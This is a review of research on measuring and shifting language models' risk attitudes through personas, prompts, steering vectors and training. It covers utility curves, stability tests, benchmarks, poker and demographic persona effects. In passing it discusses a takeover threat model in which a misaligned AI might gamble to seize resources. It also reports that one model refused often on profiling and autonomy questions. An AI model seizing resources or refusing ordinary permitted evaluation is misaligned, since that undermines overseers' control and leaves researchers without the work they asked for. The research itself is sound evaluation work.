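# Shifting the risk attitudes of language models with personas, prompts and steering vectors

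## Gambles, risk attitudes and the points at which a model can be influenced

People increasingly use language models, which are programs that continue text, to make decisions about money or advise on them. Many of these decisions involve gambles, which are options whose payoffs have stated probabilities, such as a 50% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing. If a model consistently tends to accept or reject such gambles, economists would say it has a risk attitude. Researchers have shifted models' choices by describing a person for the model to play, telling it to be bold or careful, adding numbers to its internal signals while it runs, or training it further.

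In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) point to models that negotiate for a client, process the information behind lending decisions and advise households on saving. A client who hands over such a task cannot specify in advance how much risk is acceptable in every case. In the cases left unspecified, the model's decisions depend on its default risk attitude, which is the one its choices show when the prompt specifies none.

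### Expected value, certainty equivalents and CARA

The expected value of a gamble is its average payoff, calculated by multiplying each payoff by its probability and adding the results. A coin flip that pays $100 or nothing has an expected value of $50. A risk-neutral agent considers only expected value, so it is indifferent between the coin flip and a sure $50. In *Prospect Theory*, Kahneman and Tversky (1979) call a person risk-averse if they prefer a sure sum to any gamble with that sum as its expected value. Someone with the opposite preference is risk-seeking.

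These labels give the direction of an agent's risk attitude but not its strength. Economists measure the strength with the certainty equivalent, the guaranteed sum that an agent values exactly as much as the gamble. An agent is risk averse if its certainty equivalent is below the gamble's expected value, risk seeking if it is above, and risk neutral if the two are equal (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2025, *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*).

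Predicting a certainty equivalent requires a utility function, which converts dollars into the value an agent places on them. The agent ranks gambles by their average utility instead of their average payoff, and it is risk-averse if each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. Recent training experiments use the constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) function u(x) = −exp(−ax), where a larger a means more risk aversion.

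*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) works through the coin flip with a = 0.01 per dollar and X as the uncertain payoff. If the agent wins, exp(−aX) is exp(−1), or 0.368; if it loses, exp(−aX) is 1. The expected value of exp(−aX) is the average of the two, 0.684, so the certainty equivalent is −(1/a) × ln(0.684), or about $38. The agent therefore takes the gamble over a sure $37 and declines it for a sure $39. It does not always prefer certainty, since it would also take the gamble over a sure $5.

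"Constant" means that the agent's risk aversion doesn't change with its wealth. If the agent already owns w dollars, every term in the calculation is multiplied by exp(−aw), which cancels, so rich and poor CARA agents with the same a make the same choices. Utility also has an upper limit of zero, which limits how much a chance at a prize can be worth. However large a prize replaced the $100, the coin flip would still be worth less than $70 to an agent with a = 0.01, and a 1% chance of a very large prize would be worth about $1.

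Thornley and MacAskill (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, rely on both properties when they recommend CARA as a target for training. They argue that if an AI system had goals its developers did not intend, but was risk-averse in this way, it would choose a small and fairly reliable payment over an uncertain attempt to seize vast resources. They also show that an agent with a = 0.000001 is close to risk neutral over small sums, being roughly indifferent between a sure $1,000 and a 50% chance of $2,001, but is very cautious when the sums run into the millions. A test that uses only small gambles can therefore miss this caution.

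### The fourfold pattern and the prospect theory parameters

People do not choose like CARA agents. Kahneman and Tversky gave students and university staff hypothetical choices between sums of Israeli currency. Of 95 respondents, 80% preferred a sure 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000, although the gamble has the higher expected value. When the same sums were losses, 92% preferred the gamble, an 80% chance of losing 4,000, to a sure loss of 3,000.

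People's preferences also changed when the probabilities were very small. In a group of 66, 86% preferred a 90% chance of 3,000 to a 45% chance of 6,000, but 73% preferred a 0.1% chance of 6,000 to a 0.2% chance of 3,000. The two options in each pair have the same expected value.

Tversky and Kahneman measured the pattern in dollars in *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992). They had 25 graduate students choose between each gamble and a series of sure amounts, and estimated the certainty equivalent from the point where a student switched between the two. The table lists the median certainty equivalents for $100 gambles next to those from the CARA formula with a = 0.01.

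| Chance | Expected gain or loss | Students, chance to win $100 | CARA agent, chance to win $100 | Students, chance to lose $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $5 | $14 | $3 | −$8 |
| 25% | $25 | $25 | $17 | −$23.50 |
| 50% | $50 | $36 | $38 | −$42 |
| 75% | $75 | $52 | $64 | −$63 |
| 95% | $95 | $78 | $92 | −$84 |

The typical student valued a gamble with a small chance of winning at nearly three times its average payoff, and one with a near-certain win at well below its average payoff. The typical student would also pay $8 to avoid a 5% risk of losing $100, but preferred to gamble when the loss was likely. Psychologists call this the fourfold pattern: risk seeking for unlikely gains and likely losses, and risk aversion for likely gains and unlikely losses. Of the 25 students, 22 showed all four parts.

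At even odds, the students and the CARA agent are close, at $36 and $38. Testing only coin flips would therefore suggest that they have the same risk attitude and miss the large difference between them at a 5% chance. This is a reason to distrust any single number as a summary of a person's or a model's risk attitude.

Prospect theory, the account that Kahneman and Tversky built on these findings, splits the attitude into parts. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Making Behavior Evaluation Framework for LLMs under Uncertain Context*, fitted three parameters to the choices of language models:

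- Curvature, σ. A gain of x has the value v(x) = x^(1−σ). The agent's valuation of gains is risk-neutral at σ = 0, risk-averse above it and risk-seeking below it.
- Loss aversion, λ. A loss of x has the value v(−x) = −λ·x^(1−σ). With λ = 2, a loss hurts twice as much as an equal gain pleases.
- Probability weighting, α. A probability p counts as w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^α). At α = 1 the weight equals the probability, and below 1 small probabilities count for more than they should.

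Tversky and Kahneman found that their students had a median exponent of 0.88 (σ = 0.12) and a median λ of 2.25. They used a slightly different weighting formula, with a median parameter of 0.61 for gains, which gives a 5% chance a weight of about 13%. The formula fits well for probabilities between 5% and 95%. They warn that people may greatly overweight or ignore chances closer to zero, so the fitted curve is a poor guide to one-in-a-million prospects.

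Notation varies between papers. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) use σ for the exponent itself, so 1 means risk neutrality and lower values mean risk aversion. A σ of 0.9 therefore indicates mild risk aversion in their paper but extreme risk aversion on Jia and colleagues' scale.

### How a language model "chooses"

A fitting procedure can return tidy parameters for choices that follow no settled attitude, so it helps to know what a model's choice consists of. Buchanan and Foster use a prompt that describes two investment portfolios by their expected return and standard deviation, asks for A or B only, and ends with the words "I choose Option". The model has to supply the next token, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a symbol. For every token in its vocabulary it computes a score, the logit. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

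P(A) = exp(u_A/τ) / Σ exp(u_j/τ)

Here u_A is the logit of the token A, the sum runs over all tokens j in the vocabulary, and τ is the temperature, a setting that controls randomness. The odds of A against B depend only on the gap between their logits, divided by τ. Suppose A's logit is 2 higher than B's and other tokens have negligible probability. The program then prints A about 88% of the time at a temperature of 1, 98% at 0.5 and 73% at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of printing the token with the highest logit approaches 100%.

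Buchanan and Foster prove that this rule is mathematically identical to a standard economic model in which a person picks the option with the highest sum of utility and random noise. The logits take the place of the utilities, and the temperature scales the noise. To find the strength of a preference, researchers need many choices from a human subject but only a single run of an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. For closed models, they usually ask the same question repeatedly and count the answers; Ge and colleagues asked each question ten times.

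The one-token picture fits reasoning models less well, because they write out intermediate steps before they answer, and those steps become part of the text that determines the scores for A and B. Buchanan and Foster left such models out of their sample. The omission matters because Ge and colleagues, who tested 20 models, found that reasoning models follow expected value much more closely than conversational models do.

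Outside researchers also have less access to the newest closed models. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 5 reasons before answering unless the user turns this off, and the API rejects any temperature other than the default. An error message that a developer posted in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* suggests that OpenAI's API does not return token probabilities for reasoning models. Direct readings of logits therefore come mostly from open-weight models.

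### Prompt, activations and weights

An intervention can shift a model's choice between A and B only by changing the two logits or how the program samples from them. Changing the sampling temperature makes choices more or less random, but it cannot make the risky option more likely than the safe one when the safe one has the higher logit. One can change the logits by intervening on the input text, the model's computation as it runs or its weights.

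Users and deployers can both try to change a model's risk attitude through text. A user can ask for caution or give the model a persona, a description of the person or character it should speak or choose as. The deployer, the business that builds a product on the model, can do the same in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the conversation. Developers limit what such text can do. In the October version of its Model Spec, the published rules for its models' behaviour, OpenAI (2025) directs the models to obey users and deployers except in certain categories that call for refusal or a safer answer. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* separates a small set of hard rules, which neither group can override, from a larger set of defaults, which they can. A model's attitude to gambles would presumably count as a default. A prompt influences the model only while the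 text remains in the conversation or system prompt. Dhoot and colleagues, who wrote a risk-averse character into a system prompt, note that it gives no protection once someone removes the prompt.

Activations are the numbers that a network computes as it turns text into logits. Current language models are transformers, stacks of layers that all read from and add to one running list of numbers, the residual stream. A steering vector is a fixed direction, derived from the model's own activations, that researchers add to this stream while the model runs. Zhu and colleagues did this with Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight model from Google. Adding their vector raised the probability of the risky option, and subtracting it lowered that probability. Steering requires control of the running network, so the developer can do it, as can anyone who has downloaded open weights, but an ordinary user of a closed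 model cannot. It doesn't change the weights, so once the operator stops adding the vector, new conversations are unaffected.

Training changes the weights, the numbers that the network keeps from one run to the next. In fine-tuning, developers train a finished model further, for instance on demonstrations or on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In character training, they aim for a model that behaves as if a written description of its character were always in its prompt. Both methods require access to the weights. The change lasts until somebody trains the model again, and it affects every conversation, including those of users who do not know that anyone chose a risk attitude for them. Users can still add a persona through the prompt, however, so a lasting change may be easy to override.

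All these interventions are measured with the same two scores, and a changed answer alone does not show whether the model had a risk attitude to begin with. If it has a stable one, its certainty equivalents should stay the same when irrelevant details change, such as the order of the options. A separate question is whether a developer can set an attitude on purpose. That would mean picking a target, such as CARA with a = 0.01, and getting the model's choices to match it without a reminder in the prompt, on gambles unlike those in the training data, and even for tiny chances of vast payoffs. Training might achieve this in a model that had no stable attitude before, while an existing stable attitude might be hard to move to a chosen value.

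## How steady a model's choices are before anyone tries to shift them

If swapping the order of two options changes a model's choices as much as adding a persona does, the persona's effect is weak evidence that the model's risk attitude has changed. Researchers have therefore measured how much choices vary with order, wording and setting when the prompt specifies no risk attitude.

### Six tests on a choice of portfolios

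Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models in June 2026, seven with open weights and five closed. Several were already old, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1, both from 2024. Each prompt offered two portfolios, with expected returns of 2% to 18% and standard deviations (how widely returns vary) of 10% to 55%.

A model's logits for a single prompt always rank the options consistently, because they are numbers. Contradictions can appear only between prompts, so several of the tests compare answers to related questions.

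| Test | What a consistent chooser does | Scores of the twelve models (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Puts all the probability on the listed options | 0.758 to 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Gives A and B equal probability when both are the same portfolio | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| Monotonicity | Favours a portfolio that has both a higher return and a lower risk | 1.000 for all |
| Transitivity | Prefers X to Z if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z | 0.857 to 1.000 |
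| Continuity | Passes through indifference as a portfolio gradually improves | 1.000 for all |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keeps the same odds between A and B when a clearly worse C joins the list | 0.122 to 0.920 |

The two rows with perfect scores come from fairly easy tests. In one, a portfolio has a higher return and a lower risk, so it is an obvious choice for anyone who dislikes risk. The other, the continuity test, only requires the preference to switch somewhere along a series of steps from a worse portfolio to a better one.

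Transitivity matters more when money is involved. If a model prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, a trader can profit by selling it each portfolio in turn. Eleven of the twelve models scored above 0.95 for transitivity. In their text, Buchanan and Foster give 0.957 as the lowest score, but their results list Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, at 0.857, so about one in seven of its testable chains of preferences ended in a cycle.

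The models did much worse when the options differed only in position. When A and B were the same portfolio, nine of the twelve models put an average of more than 95% of the probability on one letter.

Adding a useless third option, C, also disturbed the models' choices between A and B. The score for this test is 2/(1 + exp(|D|)), where D is the change in the logit gap between A and B after C is added. Google's Gemma 4 31B had the lowest score, 0.122, which corresponds to a change of about 2.7 logits and multiplies or divides the odds of A against B by about 15. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest score, 0.920, which corresponds to a change of about 17% in the odds.

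Llama's high score may be less impressive than it looks. The score is calculated in logits, so a model whose preferences have only small effects on its logits can score well partly because there is little to disturb. One extra percentage point of return, with the risk term held fixed, raises a portfolio's logit by 1.48 in Gemma 4 but by only 0.04 in Llama 3.1 8B. When Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned three versions of Llama that differed only in the scale of these effects, the score fell from 0.95 to 0.50 as the scale rose from 1 to 4.

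### Why the order of options matters most near a tie

These results are consistent once we distinguish which option a model prefers from how strongly it prefers it. Suppose a model adds 0.5 logits to whichever option comes first. If it prefers one portfolio by only 0.1 logits, it would choose that portfolio 52% of the time without the bias. With the bias, it would choose the portfolio 65% of the time when the portfolio comes first and 40% when it comes second, so the order decides which option the model chooses more often. If the model prefers the portfolio by 4 logits, it would choose it 98.2% of the time without the bias, 98.9% when it comes first and 97.1% when it comes second.

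Buchanan and Foster showed seven open-weight models the same pairs of portfolios in both orders and counted how often each model picked the same position both times, which meant switching portfolios. The models never did this when one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk. They did it in 14% of pairs that traded a higher return against a higher risk, and in 42% of pairs that were close to a tie.

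The 14% figure, from their appendix, contradicts the claim in their main text that position bias has no economic consequence because it affects choices only between identical portfolios. Trade-offs between return and risk are the choices that reveal a risk attitude. The problem is worse for certainty equivalents, because measuring one means looking for the point where the model is indifferent between a sure amount and a gamble. An experimenter who always lists the sure amount first could mistake a bias toward option A for caution.

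In their own estimates, Buchanan and Foster cancel out any constant bonus for the first position by asking every question in both orders and taking half the difference between the two logit gaps. This leaves the part of the gap that depends on the portfolios.

### How risk-averse the models are, and how far wording moves the estimate

Buchanan and Foster measure risk aversion by assuming that a model values a portfolio at μ − β(μ² + σ²), where μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in percent. A positive β means risk aversion. All twelve models had a positive β, from about 0.003 for Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B to 0.011 for Mistral AI's Ministral 3 8B.

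This range is wide enough to change decisions. Suppose a cautious portfolio has a return of 6% and a standard deviation of 10%, and a bold one has a return of 12% and a standard deviation of 30%. At a β of 0.003, the cautious portfolio is worth 5.6 and the bold one 8.9. At a β of 0.011, the cautious portfolio is worth 4.5 and the bold one 0.5. Qwen's estimate therefore implies choosing the bold portfolio, and Ministral's implies choosing the cautious one.

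However, some of the difference between models comes from the wording of the question. When Buchanan and Foster gave the open-weight models the same portfolios in a terser format, Ministral's β fell from 0.011 to 0.004, almost the same as Gemma 4's. Llama 3.1 8B's β fell from 0.0091, the second-highest of the twelve, to 0.0002, which is close to risk neutrality. Gemma 4's stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050 in all three wordings. Every estimate remained positive, so the changes in wording did not reverse any model's attitude to risk.

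Four small open-weight models showed more position bias when asked to explain before answering, and one of them also switched from favoring the first option to favoring the second. In Llama 3.1 8B, the bias rose from 0.17 to 2.63 logits. The estimates of β rose in two models and fell in the other two.

### Models that calculate expected value

Training a model to reason has a different effect from asking an ordinary model to explain itself. Ge and colleagues compared reasoning models with conversational ones on three pairs of gambles, each in a version with gains and a version with losses. One pair was an 80% chance of 5,000 against a sure 3,500. They varied the order of the options and the explanation they asked for (none, a single sentence or a short mathematical argument). Some prompts stated the probabilities, while others listed 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option. They also gave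 the gambles to 360 people in the United States.

The leading reasoning models in the sample, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came close to maximizing expected value. Across all the conditions, their choice rates had a correlation of 0.86 to 1 with those of a risk-neutral agent. The correlation was below 0.5 for the leading conversational models and 0.14 for people. The human figure is probably low because the gambles resemble classic examples on which people depart from expected value. None of these models closely resembled people, and the highest correlation with human choices was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5.

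Changing the order or turning gains into losses hardly affected the reasoning models but strongly affected the conversational ones. People were closer to the reasoning models in both respects, which is a reason not to treat a conversational model's unsteadiness as a human trait. Most conversational models moved towards expected value when they had to add one sentence of explanation. Asking for a mathematical argument often moved them part of the way back.

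The reasoning models are steady partly because the prompt states the probabilities. When it listed past payoffs instead, all the leading models moved away from expected value, and the conversational ones moved much further. Smaller open-weight reasoning models also moved a long way, so even a model that calculates reliably from stated odds may behave differently when it has to infer them.

Among the open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B behaved like a conversational model in its ordinary version and like a reasoning model in its mathematical version. Ge and colleagues found the same split in other pairs of models and conclude that training for mathematical reasoning is probably the main difference. Three pairs of gambles are weak evidence for a general claim about risk, but they are enough to show that the two kinds of model respond differently to the same changes.

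The newest measurements suggest that models have continued to move towards expected value. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, offered models a 50% chance of 20 tokens, a made-up currency, or a sure amount between 5 and 15. They asked each question 50 times and estimated the certainty equivalent. Because the sure amounts rise in whole tokens, a model that gambles when offered 9 but accepts 10 gets an estimate of about 9.5, which they treat as risk-neutral.

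Among OpenAI's full-size models, the certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The answers also became steadier over these generations. Mikaelson and colleagues propose that both trends occurred because the models increasingly calculate the expected value, which is the same however the question is phrased. As evidence, they found that the older models were closer to risk neutrality when the format made the calculation easier, for instance when all the sure amounts appeared together.

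Older models could often calculate expected value, however. In a separate comparison across seven model families, two other language models classified the explanations in 13,538 replies that departed from expected value. Most of the older models had stated an expected value in at least 93% of these replies, and it was rarely wrong, but they then gave more weight to details of the scenario. The newer models more often followed the expected value they calculated. Among a sample of replies that followed expected value, the share that never discussed the scenario rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. Written explanations may not show what drove a choice, so this evidence is only suggestive.

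Three of the four 2026 models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and xAI's Grok 4.6, were almost completely stable. Reversing the options did not change their certainty equivalents at all. Claude Opus 5's certainty equivalent changed by 0.95 tokens with the order of the options and by 1.46 depending on whether the sure amounts appeared together or separately. This made Opus 5 the least stable of the four, although the paper calls it substantially more stable than the others. The paper measures stability by the size of the variation, so a higher number means a less stable model.

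### Stakes, recipients and stories

A model that chooses consistently on one gamble may still have a different attitude to risk on another. Mikaelson and colleagues offered models a coin flip that paid 50% above or below its average payoff, and raised that average from $10 to $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral at $10, but at $10 million its certainty equivalent was about 8% below the average payoff. The shortfall grew from about 5% to 15% for Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and from 10% to 24% for Claude Sonnet 5. For two older open-weight models, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-8B, the certainty equivalent stayed within 4% of the average payoff at every stake.

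The models grow more cautious as the stakes rise, but far more gradually than CARA predicts. A CARA agent with a = 0.04 would also value the $10 gamble at 5% below its average, but it would value the $1,000 version, a coin flip between $500 and $1,500, at only about $517, or 48% below. The models' gap only triples while the stakes rise a millionfold, and no single value of a fits that pattern. A CARA parameter measured at one scale may therefore misrepresent these models' default risk attitude.

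The recipient of the tokens also affected some models' choices. When the tokens were for a human instead of the model itself, the certainty equivalent fell from 9.60 to 7.76 for Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and from 9.10 to 7.98 for Opus 5. GPT-5.6 Sol stayed at 9.50. Persona tests on Kimi K3 would need to keep the recipient fixed, since changing it can shift the certainty equivalent by nearly two tokens.

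In thirteen realistic scenarios, most of the models made choices close to those that maximise expected value. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash became strongly risk-averse only when investing a teachers' pension fund, while Opus 5 did so in six scenarios. One of these offered a choice between an AI system making a guaranteed 14 of every 100 decisions without human review and a gamble with equal chances of 80 or 10. Opus 5 chose the guaranteed 14 over the gamble, which averaged 45, and explained that it did not regard autonomy as something to maximise.

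This may not be a risk attitude. A model that does not value extra autonomy has no reason to gamble for it, whatever its general attitude to risk. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate a model's attitude to risk from how much it values each extra unit of a good. The same doubt applies to choices about money, but it is stronger for autonomy because developers train models to accept oversight.

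Claude Opus 5.5 refused too often to be profiled. Even on gambles presented without a story, its refusal rate reached 33% in some conditions. On the autonomy question, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the guaranteed option came first. The order of the options can therefore determine whether the model chooses or refuses, and dropping the refusals from the analysis could leave an unrepresentative sample.

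### What poker adds

All of these experiments use isolated questions with a short list of answers. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) had six models play no-limit Texas Hold'em instead. In this game, players bet on two private cards before any shared cards appear. They can fold, match the current bet or raise it. Two players in each hand must make small forced bets, called blinds.

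Rong and colleagues first had six copies of the same model play poker against each other, for 30 sessions of 100 hands. They recorded how often a model voluntarily put chips in before the shared cards appeared, and how often it raised at that stage. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro voluntarily put chips in on about 18% to 23% of hands, while GPT-5.4 did so on about 45%. The differences between models were larger than the variation between one model's sessions.

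At tables with six different models, four of the six showed no statistically significant change. GPT-5.4, already the boldest, entered and raised more often, and Gemini, already among the most cautious, did so less often. When the experimenters increased the big blind from 10 to 200 chips but kept starting chips at 1,000, most models entered and raised less. GPT-5.4 mainly raised less, and Gemini hardly changed.

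Poker can show that models have styles of play that persist over thousands of hands and mostly stay the same against different opponents. This evidence is useful because poker, like many real tasks, involves long sequences of decisions with incomplete information.

Inferring a risk attitude from these styles is much harder. A poker hand has no stated probabilities, so a player who overrates weak cards will enter as many hands as one who enjoys risk. Raising can reduce uncertainty. In one recorded hand, Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised to 35 chips, everyone else folded, and it won before seeing any shared cards. Larger blinds also change which hands a risk-neutral player should play, because entering takes more chips and there are more chips to win. Separating risk attitude from skill would require comparing each model's play with a risk-neutral expert's in the same positions. The profiles also provide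 no certainty equivalent, and a 45% entry rate cannot be translated into a β or a value of a.

### Whether a fitted curve predicts the choices

Experiments with stated probabilities do allow such a translation, but only if the fitted curve describes the choices well. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, warn that many researchers interpret a utility curve without first checking how well it predicts. They fitted a wide range of utility functions, including CARA and prospect theory, to the choices of six small open-weight models, then tested each model's best function on gambles they had not used for fitting.

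The best curve predicted 94% of the choices of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 83% of those of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, two models trained to follow instructions. For the versions without that training, the figures were 70% and 75%. A mathematical version of Qwen reached 74%, and a small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1 reached only 60%. Guessing between two options would get about half right. No curve can reach 100% if choices near a tie are partly random, but at 60% a fitted parameter describes the model's behaviour so poorly that a change in it after an intervention would mean little.

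The reasoning model's low score seems to conflict with Ge and colleagues' finding that reasoning models are the easiest to predict. The choice of gambles may explain this. Wang and colleagues included many pairs with equal expected values. A model that only compares expected values has no reason to prefer either option in such a pair, so its answers may depend on position or chance.

The choice of questions affects the fit in the portfolio experiment too. On pairs that Buchanan and Foster selected to be informative, their formula explained 89% to 98% of the variation in the open-weight models' logit gaps. On randomly drawn pairs it explained only 48% to 71%, although the estimates of β changed little.

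Predicting a model's choices almost perfectly may not be enough to determine its risk attitude. Ge and colleagues fitted two versions of prospect theory to GPT-5.1's choices within three pairs of gambles with stated probabilities, and both versions matched the choices almost exactly. But on their scale, where 1 is risk-neutral, one version gave a curvature of 0.87, which indicates mild risk aversion, and the other gave 1.33, which indicates risk seeking.

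## Demographic personas: age, gender and minority status

An early way to change a model's fitted parameters was to give it a persona, such as a 60-year-old widow in a rural area, and ask it to choose between gambles as she would. After collecting choices from many personas, researchers fit parameters for each group and compare men with women or the young with the old. Comparing a persona prompt with one that has no persona instead measures how much adopting any persona changes the model's choices.

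### Three models from early 2024

Jia and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.0 Pro, all long since replaced by newer models. Their template gave each persona an age, sex, education, marital status and place of residence. In a second round they added sexual orientation, disability, race, religion and political affiliation. The template ended with an instruction to consider the risk preferences of a person with these characteristics.

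The model then chose between paired gambles in three lists. In every row of the first list, option A had a 30% chance of paying 20 and otherwise paid 5. Option B had a 10% chance of paying a larger prize, which rose from 34 in row 1 to 850 in row 14, and otherwise paid 2. The model replied with the number of the last row in which it would still take A. A risk-neutral agent would answer 7, because in that row A has an expected value of 9.5 and B has 9.3. A cautious agent would switch to B later, but so would one that gives too little weight to a 10% chance. The second list had much likelier prizes, which helps to distinguish caution from this underweighting. The third list consisted of coin flips with possible losses, and the model's answer to it gives the loss aversion parameter, λ.

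Jia and colleagues collected 300 runs per condition and converted each set of switching points into σ (curvature; higher is more risk-averse), α (probability weighting) and λ. The table shows the average σ with no persona and with randomly assembled personas. The dollar figures are certainty equivalents for a 50% chance of $100, calculated from each model's average σ and α.

| Model | σ, no persona | σ, random personas | Value of the coin flip, no persona | Value of the coin flip, random personas |
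|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.60 | 0.26 | $20 | $37 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.31 | 0.34 | $33 | $30 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.50 | 0.75 | $24 | $8 |

Adding a persona made GPT-4 Turbo much bolder and Gemini much more cautious. Claude's σ hardly changed, but its λ fell from 6.3 to 2.6. The personas were a random mix, so no single group can explain these shifts, but the template's closing sentence about risk preferences might, since it appeared only in the persona prompts. A control prompt that kept this sentence but mentioned only a "person", with no description, would test this.

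The choice of persona mattered far less. GPT-4 Turbo's σ was 0.037 lower for female personas than for male ones, which raises the value of the coin flip from about $36 to $38 and runs against the stereotype that women are more risk-averse. Age had no detectable effect on σ in any of the three models. Claude 3 Opus was less risk-averse when its persona had not finished high school (σ lower by 0.043) or was married (lower by 0.023). None of the basic attributes detectably changed Gemini's σ, but its λ was higher for personas under 25 and lower for those with little schooling.

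Some of these results are probably due to chance. Of the 81 coefficients for the basic attributes across the three models and three parameters, 12 were statistically significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about four.

The result that drew most attention is that Claude 3 Opus was more risk-averse when given a homosexual, bisexual or asexual persona than a heterosexual one, with differences in σ of 0.044, 0.049 and 0.057 respectively. These estimates are about three to four standard errors from zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation. They lower the value of the coin flip from about $30 to $27 or $28. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini showed no such effect on σ.

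The paper's abstract lists physical disability alongside sexual orientation, but the evidence for disability is much weaker. Claude's σ rose by only 0.02 (standard error 0.01), which is equivalent to about a dollar on the coin flip. The asterisks in that results table also fit a 10% significance threshold better than the 5% stated in its note.

In the human sample that Jia and colleagues use, σ has an average of 0.48 and a standard deviation of 0.33. Claude's shifts for sexual-minority personas are 0.13 to 0.17 of that standard deviation, and GPT-4 Turbo's gender difference is 0.11 of it. Giving GPT-4 Turbo any persona at all shifted its σ by a full standard deviation.

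### Three tasks that disagree

Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, found a far larger gap between male and female personas, but it shrank as the task changed and then vanished. They tested two small open-weight models from 2024, Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, with 400 short biographies split evenly between men and women and across each decade of age from 20 to 60.

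In the first task, the model read a biography and labelled the person risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse. In the second, it read the historical returns and standard deviations of US Treasury notes and a fund of large American companies' shares, then pretended to be the person and divided $10 between the two for one month. In the third, it compared gambles with lists of sure amounts, again as the person, and Liu and colleagues fitted a prospect theory curve to the answers. Their α is the curve's exponent on gains, where 1 means risk-neutral and higher values mean risk-seeking. The table calls it the gains exponent to distinguish it from Jia and colleagues' α.

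| Measure | Llama, men | Llama, women | OLMo, men | OLMo, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share with the label "risk-averse" | 24.5% | 94.5% | 16% | 90% |
| Amount in shares, out of $10 | $6.33 | $5.11 | $7.13 | $6.50 |
| Gains exponent | 1.218 | 1.219 | 1.005 | 1.005 |
| Loss aversion, λ | 0.52 | 0.49 | 1.03 | 1.04 |

Llama labelled nearly every female persona risk-averse, but when it answered as those personas, it put more than half of their money in shares. The historical returns it was shown affected its investments more than gender did. When Liu and colleagues showed it returns from recessions only, its investment fell by about $1.90 for both sexes.

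Age produced a similar pattern. Llama labelled 54% of people in their twenties risk-averse and 72% of those in their fifties, and it invested $6.51 for the younger group and $4.31 for the older. The gains exponent barely changed, from 1.222 to 1.215. Llama's λ rose from 0.37 to 0.57, which would fit the idea that older people mind losses more, but OLMo's fell slightly.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the models may be unable to use demographic details in a complex economic decision. Alternatively, Llama may repeat a stereotype without acting on it. A model can label a woman "risk-averse" from an association between words, without weighing one amount of money against another. The same association could shift a single number, such as a sum to invest, but have no influence on a series of comparisons where the prompt states the expected value.

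This result is harder to interpret because the biographies differ in much more than gender. Liu and colleagues generated them by asking a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, what sort of person would ask various financial questions. One describes Hassan, a 28-year-old software engineer in Dubai who likes day trading. If Qwen gave the men riskier jobs and hobbies, Llama may have based its labels on those rather than on gender. One could test this by changing only the name and pronouns in each biography.

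### What the gambling task could have detected

The example in the third task's prompt is relevant to interpreting the task's null result. The gamble pays $200 with a 30% chance and $100 otherwise, so its expected value is $130. The sure amounts are $200, $178, $159, $141, $126, $112 and $100. A risk-neutral person would accept $141 and reject $126.

Ignoring probability weighting, someone with an exponent of 0.88, the median for Tversky and Kahneman's students, has a certainty equivalent of $129 and so gives the same seven answers as the risk-neutral person. The exponent would have to fall to about 0.44 before the person accepted $126, or rise to about 2.4 before they turned down $141. This gamble therefore cannot detect an ordinary difference between two people, though others in the task may be more sensitive.

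The fitting method may also have hidden differences between personas. The formula in the paper compares the switching point, in dollars, with a weighted sum of utilities, and omits the step that converts utility back into dollars. If Liu and colleagues fitted the curve that way, switching one step earlier on the list would change a persona's exponent by only about 0.02.

A follow-up test in the same paper confirms the problem. It used new biographies that state the person's attitude to risk outright. Alexandra is an entrepreneur who skydives and buys cryptocurrencies, while Emma is an accountant who avoids risk in every decision. Llama's gains exponent was 1.208 for personas like Alexandra and 1.220 for personas like Emma, and its λ was 0.42 and 0.32. Both differences are in the wrong direction, though the first is small. OLMo's parameters were almost identical for the two groups. If the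 task cannot detect a difference between personas this far apart, its failure to find one between men and women is not evidence that the model treats them alike.

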